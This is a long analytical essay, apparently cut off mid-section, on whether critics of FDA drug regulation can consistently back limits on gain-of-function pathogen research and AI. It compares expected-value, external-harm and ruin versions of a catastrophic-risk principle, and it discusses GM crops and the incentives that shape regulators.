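# Opposing Strict Drug Regulation While Restricting Gain-of-Function Research: Is There a Consistent Principle About Catastrophic Risk?

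## Two positions that seem to conflict

Rationalism and effective altruism are two overlapping movements whose members try to reason carefully about evidence and about how to do good. Many of them think that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines can be sold in the country, is too strict and that its caution costs lives. Many also want governments to stop certain gain-of-function experiments on dangerous pathogens and to restrain the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Their critics see a contradiction, or a special fear of AI presented as a general rule. Defenders answer that an escaped virus can harm everyone, while a drug can harm only the people who take it.

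### The two movements

The rationalist movement grew up in the late 2000s around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Its writers discussed cognitive bias, probability and the long-run future of technology. Many of them had great hopes for technology and distrusted government, and some were libertarians. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, formed this outlook as a child. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls reading Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a reply to predictions of famine and exhausted resources, at the age of nine. He came to see history as a long contest between the engineers who raised living standards and the people who had opposed smallpox vaccination and steam engines. When people said that technology has risks as well as benefits, he suspected them of wanting to regulate it out of existence. The essay's main example is drug approval, where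 Yudkowsky thinks "the many silent deaths of regulation" outweigh the few visible deaths that come from not regulating.

Effective altruism began with donors and philosophers who asked which charities do the most good for each dollar. Part of the movement then turned to longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations should weigh heavily in present choices, and therefore to existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. Rationalists and effective altruists both helped spread fears about AI. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), a hostile account, traces those fears from debates among academics and internet writers to these two movements, which gave them their present form. The libertarian influence is weaker among effective altruists, most of whom lean left. They are also more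 anxious about technology than the neighbouring "progress" community, which studies how to speed up growth and invention. One speaker in Asterisk's *The EA Progress Studies War Is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue* attributed the difference to temperament, saying that effective altruists worry about what could go wrong while the progress community is excited about what could go right, but admitted that this was a massive oversimplification.

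Members of both movements disagree about all three positions. The economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok, who posts on LessWrong, distrusts regulators of both medicine and AI. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) argues that concern about AI safety and calls for government control tend to go together but should not, because governments are poor stewards of the risks. Tabarrok also wrote *We Need Major, But Not Radical, FDA Reform*. Members differ, too, on how far to restrict pathogen research. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Advice on communicating in and around the biosecurity policy*, one member warned colleagues against the tone of "Biosecurity Is Simple, I Would Just Ban All GOF" (gain of function). It is hard to say how many people hold all three positions. The combination is common enough to need explaining, but an explanation that fits one member may not fit another.

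### What the FDA requires before a drug is sold

Under the U.S. Code (2020), nobody may put a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application, which must include full reports of the investigations into whether the drug is safe and effective. A company with good results from preliminary tests asks the FDA for permission to try the drug on people. It then runs trials in three phases, each with more patients than the last. These trials can involve thousands of people and take several years. FDA staff review the data and inspect the factories before deciding whether to approve the drug.

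Since 1962, drug makers have had to prove that a drug works, as well as that it is safe. Before then, according to the FDA's history, doctors could recommend a drug on little more than opinion. One official quoted there thought the requirement for "adequate and well-controlled studies" was more radical than the effectiveness requirement itself, and that it changed all of medical science.

That standard still governs approval. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance, repeats the legal test, which requires studies that allow qualified experts to conclude, fairly and responsibly, that the drug will have the effect its label claims. A study counts as well controlled if its design can separate the drug's effect from spontaneous recovery, the placebo effect and biased observation, usually by comparing treated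 patients with a control group. A company can meet the test with more than one such study, or with a single study plus confirmatory evidence, and the draft explains how the single-study route can work. The agency must also find that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and a riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit.

Under this system, a drug's maker bears the burden of proof and must meet it before the first sale. The harm the FDA weighs falls mostly on the patients who would take the drug. Some of them might gladly accept the risk, but with limited exceptions they cannot take the drug until the FDA has finished its review.

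### What gain-of-function research is

Broadly defined, gain-of-function research includes much of ordinary biology. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) applies "gain of function" to any genetic mutation that confers a new or enhanced ability, and adds that such changes often happen in nature. Bacteria that make human insulin, for example, have gained a function. The American Society for Microbiology credits the technique with helping vaccine and cancer research, and describes the experiments that raise safety concerns as "an extremely small subset" of the field, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding 'dangerous' life sciences research*.

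This debate concerns gain-of-function research in the narrow sense, meaning work that could make a pathogen more transmissible, more harmful or harder to counter, especially one that might then start a pandemic. Public argument over it began in 2011 with two projects on H5N1 bird flu, both paid for by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. People feared that the virus might escape by accident and that the published results might help someone misuse it. US policy has since mostly used the term in this narrow sense. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for a category labeled dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research.

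How much research the narrow sense covers depends on who applies it. Upworthy Science's *Are the gains from gain-of-function research worth the risks?* reported around 2023 that only three projects had met the criteria for special review by the US health department since 2017, and that two of them received funding. NIH funded about 11,000 applications in 2022 alone. Such work may be rare, or officials may read the criteria narrowly. In the dispute over NIH-funded research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, according to the Congressional Research Service, some observers thought that a 2014 federal funding pause and the later review should both have covered the project. Others replied that the work had not made the virus more transmissible, and NIH reportedly concluded that it fell outside the criteria. The count of three includes only projects that officials recognised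 as meeting the criteria, so the true number of worrying experiments could be higher.

How much the two positions conflict depends on whether "gain-of-function research" is meant broadly or narrowly. Halting it in the broad sense would restrict biology far more than the FDA restricts drugs, and someone who wanted that could hardly object to overcautious regulators without being inconsistent. A ban on the narrow kind would affect far fewer laboratories.

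### The charge of inconsistency

Even the narrow ban is awkward for a critic of the FDA. Critics usually complain that a drug regulator delays too much because it takes the blame for approving a bad drug but not for the patients who die waiting for a good one. A board that reviews virus experiments has the same incentives, since nobody will count the deaths if it blocks a study that would have led to a vaccine. Virologists who defend the research make a similar argument. One quoted by the Congressional Research Service argues that scientists can either wait for a new virus to arise and then fight it, or anticipate it and "preemptively build our arsenals". Opponents deny that the work has produced such defences and think that safer methods, such as computer modelling, could serve as well. But that means judging the value of research before anyone has done it, and critics of the FDA do not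 trust officials to make that kind of judgement.

The sharpest public attacks concern AI. In 2024, when California's legislature was considering a bill on the safety of large AI models, the libertarian magazine Reason published *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. The article praises effective altruism for having "injected pragmatism" into charity, but says that AI "exposes a flaw in the movement: a powerful faction of doomsayers", and that the result is "lobbying to create agencies with utterly alarming authority". It blames longtermism, arguing that if extinction would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it is, a longtermist can justify almost any measure against "whatever they view as existential risk".

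Reason does not mention drugs or pathogens, so the comparison has to be drawn for it, but its main complaint about the Californian bill fits the FDA closely. The bill, it says, would make developers "prove a negative to a hostile regulator before proceeding". A drug company might describe its own position in much the same terms. (The article probably overstates the bill's demands. It says developers would have to prove that a model could never cause critical damage, and a few lines later it complains that the text uses some form of the word "reasonable" more than thirty times.)

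At a Senate hearing in May 2023, senators and witnesses drew the parallel openly, citing the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as models for an AI agency. Mangu-Ward (2024), in *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*, also in Reason, replied that such an agency would stifle innovation and that the largest companies would help write its rules. She argues that nobody knows where AI is going, least of all politicians, and she does not claim to know that it is safe. Her position is at least consistent, because she distrusts the regulator whatever the technology. Those who distrust the regulator only in some cases have to explain why those cases differ.

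Part of the dispute is about how dangerous AI is, not about consistency. Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, also for Reason, objects that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares make an extraordinary claim about AI and support it with thought experiments instead of evidence. If this objection is right, they are wrong about the size of the danger, but they could still be applying a sound rule consistently.

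### Three explanations

A general principle may explain all three positions. Roughly, this tail-risk principle is that governments should leave people free to take risks that are bounded and mostly their own, but restrict activities that could impose irreversible mass harm on others. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay came close to this principle in a comment, arguing that lessons from the regulation of medicine do not carry over to technology as a whole. An unsafe steam engine in the 1800s might have killed dozens of people, the reader wrote, and the historical record cannot reflect how much more destructive technology has since become.

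A less flattering account is that people who hold the three positions are ordinary sceptics of regulation who have made one exception, for AI, because it frightens them. On this account, they bring up pathogens because a ban on reckless virology sounds sensible to nearly everyone. Favouring strict regulation of AI while opposing regulation in most other fields is called AI exceptionalism.

People may also hold both positions without any special principle. They may simply weigh harms and benefits case by case, and find that drug approval does more harm than good while certain virus experiments offer little and risk a great deal. Suppose a line of research would save 1,000 lives a year but had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that kills 50 million. The expected loss is 500 lives a year, so someone who only compares expected lives saved and lost would favour the research.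 Someone who follows the tail-risk principle, and so gives irreversible mass harm special weight, might still refuse it. People's answers to cases like this are much better evidence of how they reason than their views on the FDA, where both approaches can lead to the same verdict.

The order in which people's worries arose helps to separate the general principle from the AI exception. If they worried about pathogens or other catastrophic technologies before AI, their concern about pathogens can hardly have begun as a cover for their concern about AI. Yudkowsky says he first feared for the survival of intelligent life in 1997 or 1998, during an argument about molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of machines molecule by molecule. He told a reader that he became aware of engineered plagues after that. At the time he wanted AI to progress faster so that it would arrive before nanotechnology.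 This fits the AI exception badly, but it is one man's recollection ten years later, when AI had become his chief concern. It also doesn't show that he wanted laws against these other dangers when he first noticed them.

Effort is also evidence, because people who use a cause only as an argument should talk about it but do little work on it. Jamie E and Moss (2024) report in *EA Survey* that effective altruists rated biosecurity, the protection of people from dangerous biological agents, close behind the top two causes, global poverty and AI risk. That is higher than one would expect if biosecurity were only a debating point. But respondents can rate a cause highly without doing anything for it, and biosecurity includes much besides limits on research. Money, careers and detailed proposals that make sense even if AI never becomes dangerous would be stronger evidence.

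Accepting a verdict that goes against one's sympathies is the hardest evidence of principle to fake. A believer in the tail-risk principle who likes medical innovation should want strict control of a treatment that could spread from person to person without consent, and should leave alone an AI product that is merely annoying or disruptive. Someone who weighs harms against benefits should be willing to stop opposing a virus experiment once its benefits prove large and its risks small. If people's verdicts never go against their sympathies, and they demand more caution only when the subject is AI, a special exception for AI explains their views better than a consistent principle does.

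Such evidence is easy to misread, because people who dislike regulation will ask for it only when they think the danger is very great. The libertarian-minded people who call for limits on AI or virology are therefore bound to be those with unusually high estimates of the risk. Their willingness to make an exception may reflect those estimates more than any principle they hold.

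## The tail-risk principle, stated exactly

Yudkowsky and Soares give their version of the principle on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book about superintelligent AI. Under the heading *Are you anti-technology?* they answer no and list technologies they publicly champion: nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), augmenting human intelligence, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect consenting volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. They think customers should be free to choose an invention that endangers only themselves, provided they understand the dangers. They would "even applaud" some technologies that hurt bystanders, such as the coal London burned to industrialise, which caused a lot of lung cancer but helped to raise the general standard of living.

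They write that AI is different because of "scope". Gambling with your own life, your customers' lives, bystanders' lives, and the whole species are four different things. They add that this is especially true when a field is immature and the odds of winning are awful.

Scope would count against any technology that could kill everyone, but they offer it to explain why they distrust science in "this one particular case", and they never mention pathogens. The omission proves little, since they were writing a few paragraphs about AI for readers of a book about AI. Still, an engineered pandemic was the obvious second example, and anyone who suspects them of AI exceptionalism can fairly point out that they did not use it.

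The scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) has the same worry about technology in general. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, he fears "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that a small group could use to do catastrophic damage to humanity. He names deadly pandemics and antimatter bombs as possible examples. But he writes that he would probably leave the broader problem to future generations if superintelligent AI were not on the horizon.

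Yudkowsky and Soares rank the gambles without saying exactly what makes a wider one worse. It could be worse because it may kill more people, because it may kill people who never agreed to it, or because there may be no recovering from it. Each reason leads to a different rule, and the rules have different implications for pathogen research.

### Expected value

Under the expected-value version of the principle, governments should restrict an activity when its expected harm exceeds its benefit. If both are measured in lives, they should restrict it when *p* × *H* is greater than *B*, where *p* is the probability of harm, *H* is the number of deaths it would cause, and *B* is the number of lives the activity saves.

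Suppose a million people willingly take a drug that kills 1 in 10,000 of its users. The drug kills about 100 of them. Suppose a laboratory also runs a project that has the same 1 in 10,000 chance, each year, of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million people. That is an average of 1,000 deaths a year. Under the expected-value version, the drug should go on sale if it saves more than 100 lives, and the laboratory should continue if its work saves more than 1,000 lives a year.

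This rule makes no exception for catastrophes. It would allow a project that might lead to a vaccine and save 2,000 lives a year, just as it would allow a treatment that was certain to kill 1,000 patients but saved 2,000. People who criticise the FDA and oppose gain-of-function research after weighing each case separately follow this rule.

The rule does explain why unlikely disasters deserve attention. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A dispute over AI prompted the paper, but Price, a philosopher, takes the rule from ordinary safety practice. Emergency rooms, for instance, accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so dangerous. Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad, and Price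 thinks people who dismiss a catastrophic risk should carry a similar burden. But a risk can deserve serious study and still be worth taking, so the rule doesn't settle what to forbid.

The risks of pathogen research are much easier to quantify than its benefits, as *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) explains. A laboratory accident becomes a pandemic only after several steps, and analysts can estimate the probability of each step from accident records and models of how disease spreads. Nobody can list the possible benefits in the same way, because scientists don't know in advance what they will find. When the US government commissioned a study of gain-of-function research, the consultants put numbers on the accident risk but described the benefits only in words. Any confident expected-value verdict,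 for or against the research, therefore relies on a guess about the size of the benefits.

### External harm

The external-harm version restricts an activity when the risk falls on people who did not agree to it and the person taking the risk could not pay for the damage. Patients choose a drug and share in its benefits, so the rule does not restrict the drug, provided that they understand what they are taking. A virus experiment can put people on another continent at risk without their agreement.

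Soares has defended restraints on AI in this way, in response to the charge that a libertarian who wants to stop AI believes in free markets only until they make him uncomfortable. He begins with the saying that your right to swing your fist ends at your neighbour's nose. If a factory's lead dust threatens a neighbour's child, the owner should pay for the damage, and a large enough bill will push the owner to contain the dust or use another metal.

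Billing people for the damage they cause fails when it exceeds everything they own. Lawyers call such people judgment-proof. Steven Shavell's *The judgment proof problem* (1986) explains the consequences. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm has little reason to insure fully, because 70% of the premium would cover the $70,000 they could never pay anyway. They may sensibly buy too little insurance, or none, and then take risks they would avoid if they had to bear the full cost.

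Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. Soares imagines a hundred people who each have a 1% chance of causing damage worth ten times what they can pay. On average one of them will cause it, so they can cover the expected loss by each putting a tenth of their means into a pool. Insurance against the end of the world can't work like this, because nobody would be left to make a claim, so an insurer could sell the policy for almost nothing. Soares's "apocalypse insurance" therefore has to pay out in advance. Developers would pay everyone whose life they put at risk an amount those people would accept, much as an airline might in theory owe a tiny sum to everyone it flies over. Developers who could not afford the payments would have to stop. Soares does not expect anyone to set this up, and he supports a shutdown enforced by states as a last resort.

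The argument applies beyond AI, and Farquhar and his co-authors use much the same reasoning for gain-of-function research. They note that many universities insure themselves, but no university could pay for a catastrophe. They attribute the 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright in England to poorly maintained drains, but prosecutors could not show that any particular party had been negligent. The government, farmers and shoppers paid instead. Farquhar and his co-authors would make laboratories buy liability insurance or pay a charge that a public body sets after assessing the risk. Each grant application would include this cost, so funders could weigh a project's scientific promise against its full price.

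They present this as an alternative to fixed rules about which techniques are too risky because, they write, "more important research merits more risk". So the external-harm version doesn't by itself justify a ban on dangerous experiments. Someone who wants a ban must also argue that no laboratory could afford the price.

The imaginary laboratory probably could not. If officials value a life at $10 million, its 1,000 expected deaths would cost $10 billion a year. An actual disaster would cost $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output, and no insurer could pay that. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a global pandemic would bankrupt even the companies that insure other insurers. They suggest capping liability and leaving the most extreme risks to regulators, and they compare their scheme with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made American nuclear operators buy as much insurance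 as the market would sell. But above the cap the laboratory is judgment-proof again, so the scheme fails for the disasters that people fear most.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, points out two further limits of compulsory insurance. It may keep people with few assets out of worthwhile activities. It also makes people more careful only if the insurer can observe their care, and otherwise it weakens their reason to take care. An insurer can check a laboratory's safety cabinets more easily than it can observe how carefully the researchers work.

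London's coal fits this version badly. The people who developed lung cancer had not agreed to breathe the smoke, and the owners of the chimneys did not compensate them. Londoners shared in the wealth that followed, but those who died early got less of it. Anyone who applauds the result is weighing total benefit against total harm. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore seem to accept the expected-value version for limited harms, even to bystanders, and something stricter when the whole species is at stake.

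### Ruin

The stricter rule, the ruin version, restricts an activity when it could cause an unrecoverable loss. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) state it most fully in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They start from a gambler who loses everything and cannot return to the table. Mathematicians call this point an absorbing barrier, because a process that reaches it stops permanently, however good its prospects were.

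The ruin version of the precautionary principle applies only to harm that could spread through a whole system and never be undone. Everything else is left to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Where the principle applies, the people who propose an activity must show to near scientific certainty that it is safe, which is a stricter burden than the FDA puts on drug makers. Someone who accepts this principle and criticises the FDA therefore can't object in principle to putting the burden of proof on the innovator. They have to argue that drugs are the wrong kind of product for that burden.

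Part of the case for this rule is about repetition. If each trial carries an independent probability *p* of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* trials is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Researchers measure exposure in laboratory-years, where one laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year. A hundred laboratories like the imaginary one would complete 1,000 laboratory-years in a decade, and the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. The chance would be 63% after 10,000 laboratory-years and would exceed 99% after 50,000, even though each laboratory's annual risk stayed at 0.01%. Taleb and his co-authors conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

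That conclusion assumes that the risk never falls and the activity never ends. If the hundred laboratories halved their accident rate every ten years, the chance of a disaster over all future time would level off at about 18%. That is still alarming, but a disaster would be far from certain, and there would be a reason to improve safety as well as a reason to stop. The expected-value version also accounts for repetition, since it adds 1,000 expected deaths for each laboratory-year.

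The two versions differ in how they measure the harm of ruin. Taleb and colleagues add up the destruction over as long as it lasts. If it lasts forever, the harm is infinite, and so is the expected harm at any probability above zero. No finite benefit can outweigh that. On this reasoning, destroying everything is far more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it.

A pandemic that killed 10 million people would be horrific, but humanity would recover from it. So the ruin version, taken strictly, doesn't forbid the imaginary laboratory's work unless something much worse could escape. Suppose instead that the same 1 in 10,000 chance threatened all eight billion people. The expected loss would be 800,000 lives a year. The expected-value version would still allow the project if it saved 900,000, but the ruin version would forbid it whatever the benefit.

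| Imaginary case | Expected value | External harm | Ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drug kills 100 of a million willing users | Allow if it saves more than 100 lives | Allow | Allow |
| A laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing 10 million people | Allow if it saves more than 1,000 lives a year | Allow only if the laboratory can pay for the risk | Allow, unless an unrecoverable disaster is also possible |
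| A laboratory has the same chance of killing everyone | Allow if it saves more than 800,000 lives a year | Stop, because nobody could pay | Stop |

Anyone who wants to use the ruin version against pathogen research must therefore either show that a laboratory could start a pandemic that ends civilisation or count lesser disasters as ruin. The looser definition covers more research, but it also makes it harder to keep the rule from covering medicine and industry. A death from a drug is also irreversible for the patient. The phrase "irreversible mass harm" separates the cases only if it means harm from which society as a whole could not recover, or at least harm that would keep spreading after people tried to stop it.

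Other writers give catastrophe special weight without treating it as infinitely bad. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposes two principles for regulators. If a harm is irreversible and they know little about its size or likelihood, they should accept some loss now to keep open the option of preventing it later. If an outcome could be catastrophic, they should take special precautions against the worst case. Pausing an experiment keeps options open because the laboratory can run it next year if the worry turns out to be groundless, whereas nobody can recall an escaped virus. Delaying a drug also keeps an option open for regulators, but patients who die during the delay will never be able to take it.

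The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that people pursuing the impartial good should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He calls this rule maxipok, and Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes it. Maxipok is advice about where altruists should direct their efforts, and a government would need further reasons to turn it into a prohibition.

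*Against Maxipok*, from the research organisation Forethought, rejects maxipok, arguing that the rule depends largely on an assumption called Dichotomy, that possible futures fall sharply into two groups, very good ones and catastrophic ones. If many futures lie in between, choices that don't affect humanity's survival could still make an enormous difference, and avoiding ruin would not always come first.

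### Tiny probabilities

If ruin counts as an infinite loss, any chance of it, whether one in ten or one in a trillion, gives an infinite expected loss. The rule therefore ranks a reckless experiment no worse than one that almost certainly can't hurt anyone. The expected-value version has a milder form of this problem, because a large enough imagined disaster can outweigh any real benefit. In an extreme example, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens some enormous harm if you refuse. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always raise the threat until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

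The obvious reply is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. A *Summary* of Petra Kosonen's work on tiny probabilities notes that this protects people from the mugger. But Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that it has problems of its own. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, they prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. Under a reckless theory, people should give up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something enormously better. Under a timid theory, they may pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Under a non-transitive theory, option A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

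A chain of trades shows how the problem arises. You start with a certain benefit, and someone offers to make the prize vastly larger if you let your chance of success fall by one hundredth of its present value. It seems timid to refuse. But after 2,000 such trades, each as attractive as the last, your chance of winning anything is about one in half a billion. You must either accept this gamble, refuse one of the trades, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Francis's *Summary* of the paper gives everyday examples. It would be unreasonably timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for tomorrow's party because your lottery ticket might win.

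Expected value is reckless in this sense if there is no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. The ruin version is timid, because it gives up any finite gain to avoid the slightest chance of ruin. Neither label refutes a rule, since at least one of the three applies to every rule. But supporters of the ruin version cannot claim that careful reasoning requires their rule.

Taleb and colleagues try to avoid paralysis without naming a threshold. Crossing the road is safe in their sense because one pedestrian's mistake doesn't kill everybody else. Nobody needs to fear ending life on Earth by scratching their nose, because nature has survived trillions of small disturbances. They ask whether local damage has a route to spread across the whole system, and they treat the probability of some risks as practically zero. That is sensible, but it gives up the claim that any probability above zero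 is decisive, and somebody still has to judge which routes are credible.

How much the mugging objection matters depends on the odds. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 is well within the range that people insure their houses against, and worrying about it doesn't require exotic decision theory. Price says something similar about AI, where worried experts give probabilities that are far from tiny. The objection has force against someone who opposes an experiment because of a disaster they can barely describe.

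### Disasters on both sides

Refusing to act can be catastrophic too. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong form of the precautionary principle is "literally paralyzing". It forbids every course of action, including regulation and doing nothing, because each carries some risk. Virologists who defend gain-of-function research make a practical version of this point when they say the work could help the world prepare for a natural pandemic.

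If research might cause ruin and stopping it might also cause ruin, the ruin version assigns both choices an infinite expected loss. The difference between them is undefined, so we can compare only the probabilities of ruin. Suppose a research programme adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unrecoverable pandemic each year but lowers the natural chance by 2 in 10,000. Someone who cares only about avoiding ruin should want the programme to continue. The ruin version then works like the expected-value version, except that it counts only the chance of ruin.

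Taleb and colleagues resist this. They think it is usually better to remove the source of a danger than to add a new intervention against it, because interventions in complex systems have effects that nobody foresees. This view has some merit, particularly when the supposed benefit is speculative and the hazard is a pathogen already stored in a laboratory. But it is an extra premise about how the world works, and it should make critics of the FDA uncomfortable, because they accuse regulators of overlooking the harm of waiting and would be overlooking the same harm in virology.

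They can keep the ruin version if they count both kinds of harm. The rule would then be to refuse an activity when it could credibly cause an unrecoverable disaster, unless refusing would make such a disaster more likely overall. Limited harms would be weighed in the ordinary way, or left to the people who choose to run the risk. This rule lacks the mathematical certainty of the infinite version, but it is probably close to what most supporters of the tail-risk principle mean.

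### Who sets the probability

Every version of the principle needs somebody to judge how likely the disaster is, and the judges often have an interest in the answer. Price recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked the agency's engineers, their estimates were nearer 1 in 100. If the estimate in the laboratory example were too high by the same factor, the true yearly risk would be 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 10,000. Expected deaths would then be one a year instead of 1,000, and few people would object to the project.

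Very low estimates are suspect even when they are honest. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion has really given the risk on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the soundness of the argument. The true probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

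Suppose the argument looks solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The second half of the formula then contributes one in a million, and the report's one in a billion adds almost nothing to that. The real risk is about a thousand times higher than the report's figure. For a disaster that would kill 10 million people, the expected loss rises from a hundredth of a life to about ten lives.

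A one-in-a-thousand chance that a safety argument is seriously flawed is not a pessimistic assumption. The philosopher Toby Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers in a large medical database would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases. A second, independent argument for safety helps because both arguments would have to fail. Correcting for possible flaws also matters less when the estimated risk is already high, since a 10% risk might become only 10.001%.

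This supports extra caution about rare catastrophes under the expected-value version, without assuming infinite harm. It also makes the infinite version harder to accept. Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case because some people feared it might destroy the Earth. No safety argument can reduce the chance of a hidden mistake to zero, so a rule that forbids any possibility of ruin would forbid the collider however good the physics was.

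Under the external-harm version, insurers could assess the risks. Farquhar and colleagues expect insurers to estimate risks honestly because they lose money when they get them wrong, whereas interested parties can pressure a government assessor. That ought to appeal to people who distrust the FDA. But insurers have little reason to build careful models for a handful of laboratories, and they will struggle to price the misuse of published results, because no court could easily trace the damage to one paper. Farquhar and colleagues think a public assessor would price that risk better. A libertarian who wants protection from such misuse may therefore end up relying on the kind of official they would not trust to judge a medicine.

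### Genetically modified crops

Taleb and colleagues' main example is genetically modified crops. They argue that these crops fall under the ruin version of the principle and that governments should severely limit them. Many rationalists support these crops, but if the argument is right, those who accept the principle must also accept the limits.

Taleb and colleagues leave small-scale nuclear energy to ordinary cost-benefit analysis because experts have studied its dangers closely and an accident does local damage. Yudkowsky and Soares, who champion nuclear energy, could agree with them about that. Taleb and colleagues consider genetically modified crops worse because the plants can breed with wild relatives, and nobody can then separate the altered genes from the natural ones. They add that modified varieties made up almost 90% of American corn and 94% of soybeans in 2014, and that corn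 is in many processed foods. A harmful variety produced by traditional breeding would tend to die out where it arose, but modern farming can spread a harmful engineered variety across a continent before anyone notices the problem.

Even if all of this is true, it doesn't follow that the crops could cause ruin. A gene may spread without doing harm, and a harmful gene may do damage that stays small. Heavy planting also differs from uncontrolled spread, because farmers can buy other seed next year. When a virus spreads from person to person, by contrast, the spread is itself the harm. To bring modified crops under the same rule, Taleb and colleagues would have to show that altered genes persist in the wild and that the damage grows as they spread.

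They say they don't need much biology for this. Nobody asks a probabilist who studies roulette whether he is a carpenter, they write, and expertise in biology cannot replace an understanding of long sequences of small risks. But the probabilist does need to know whether any outcome could kill everyone, and here that is partly a question of biology. Their treatment of vaccination shows how much depends on such facts. They exempt it because it lacks systemic risk, although a vaccination programme can also expose most of a population to a single product. If wide exposure were enough to make a risk systemic, they would have to restrict many vaccines as well as the corn. If it isn't enough, their case against the crops rests mainly on the claim about wild plants.

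The other versions of the principle would be more lenient toward the crops. Under the external-harm version, a seed company would owe money to a farmer whose field its genes had contaminated, and it could probably pay. Under the expected-value version, regulators would weigh the benefits against the likely damage. Golden rice, a variety with added vitamin A precursor for people whose diets lack the vitamin, might do well. Taleb and colleagues think this comparison leaves out the crop's largely unknown risks, and they liken the argument that such crops are needed to prevent famine to urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty.

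A rationalist can therefore accept the ruin version and still support modified crops by disputing the claim about spread. This is consistent as long as the dispute is really about the facts. Good evidence that a particular crop's genes were spreading through wild plants and doing damage that nobody could stop should then end that support.

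## Why drug approval is thought too strict

Most critics of the FDA blame incentives that would make almost anyone in the job too cautious, rather than malice or stupidity among its staff. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and well-known rationalist blogger, made this case in his 2021 Astral Codex Ten post *Adumbrations Of Aducanumab*. He wrote that if an official lets an unsafe drug through, people want the official punished, but nobody cares how many life-saving treatments the official delays.

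### Unequal blame

A regulator can approve a drug that is harmful or useless, or it can reject or delay a drug that works. People harmed by a bad approval can name the drug that hurt them, and journalists and lawyers can find them. When people die during a delay, their families blame the disease rather than the regulator, so critics call these deaths the "invisible graveyard".

Suppose an official must either approve a drug today or wait a year for one more trial. If the drug is good, it will save 5,000 lives during that year. If it is bad, it will kill 2,000 people before doctors notice. Let *q* be the probability that the drug is good. Approving it today saves more lives than it costs if

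*q* × 5,000 > (1 − *q*) × 2,000

which is true whenever *q* is above about 29%. If *q* is 80%, approval saves 3,600 lives on average. But suppose the public blames the official for every death the drug causes and for only one in a hundred of the deaths the delay causes. An official who wants to avoid blame will in effect replace the 5,000 with 50, and will hold out until *q* reaches about 98%.

The same formula can justify a strict standard. If the drug treats a milder illness and would save only 50 lives in the year, waiting for 98% is right for patients too. Alexander at first cited a cost-benefit study by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat as evidence that the FDA is much too conservative overall. A reader objected that the study covered only the 30 leading causes of premature death, and that it found the agency too strict about severe diseases but too lax about milder ones, and Alexander accepted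 the correction on Astral Codex Ten. His best statistical evidence therefore supports a less strict standard for drugs against deadly diseases, and perhaps a stricter one for drugs against milder diseases.

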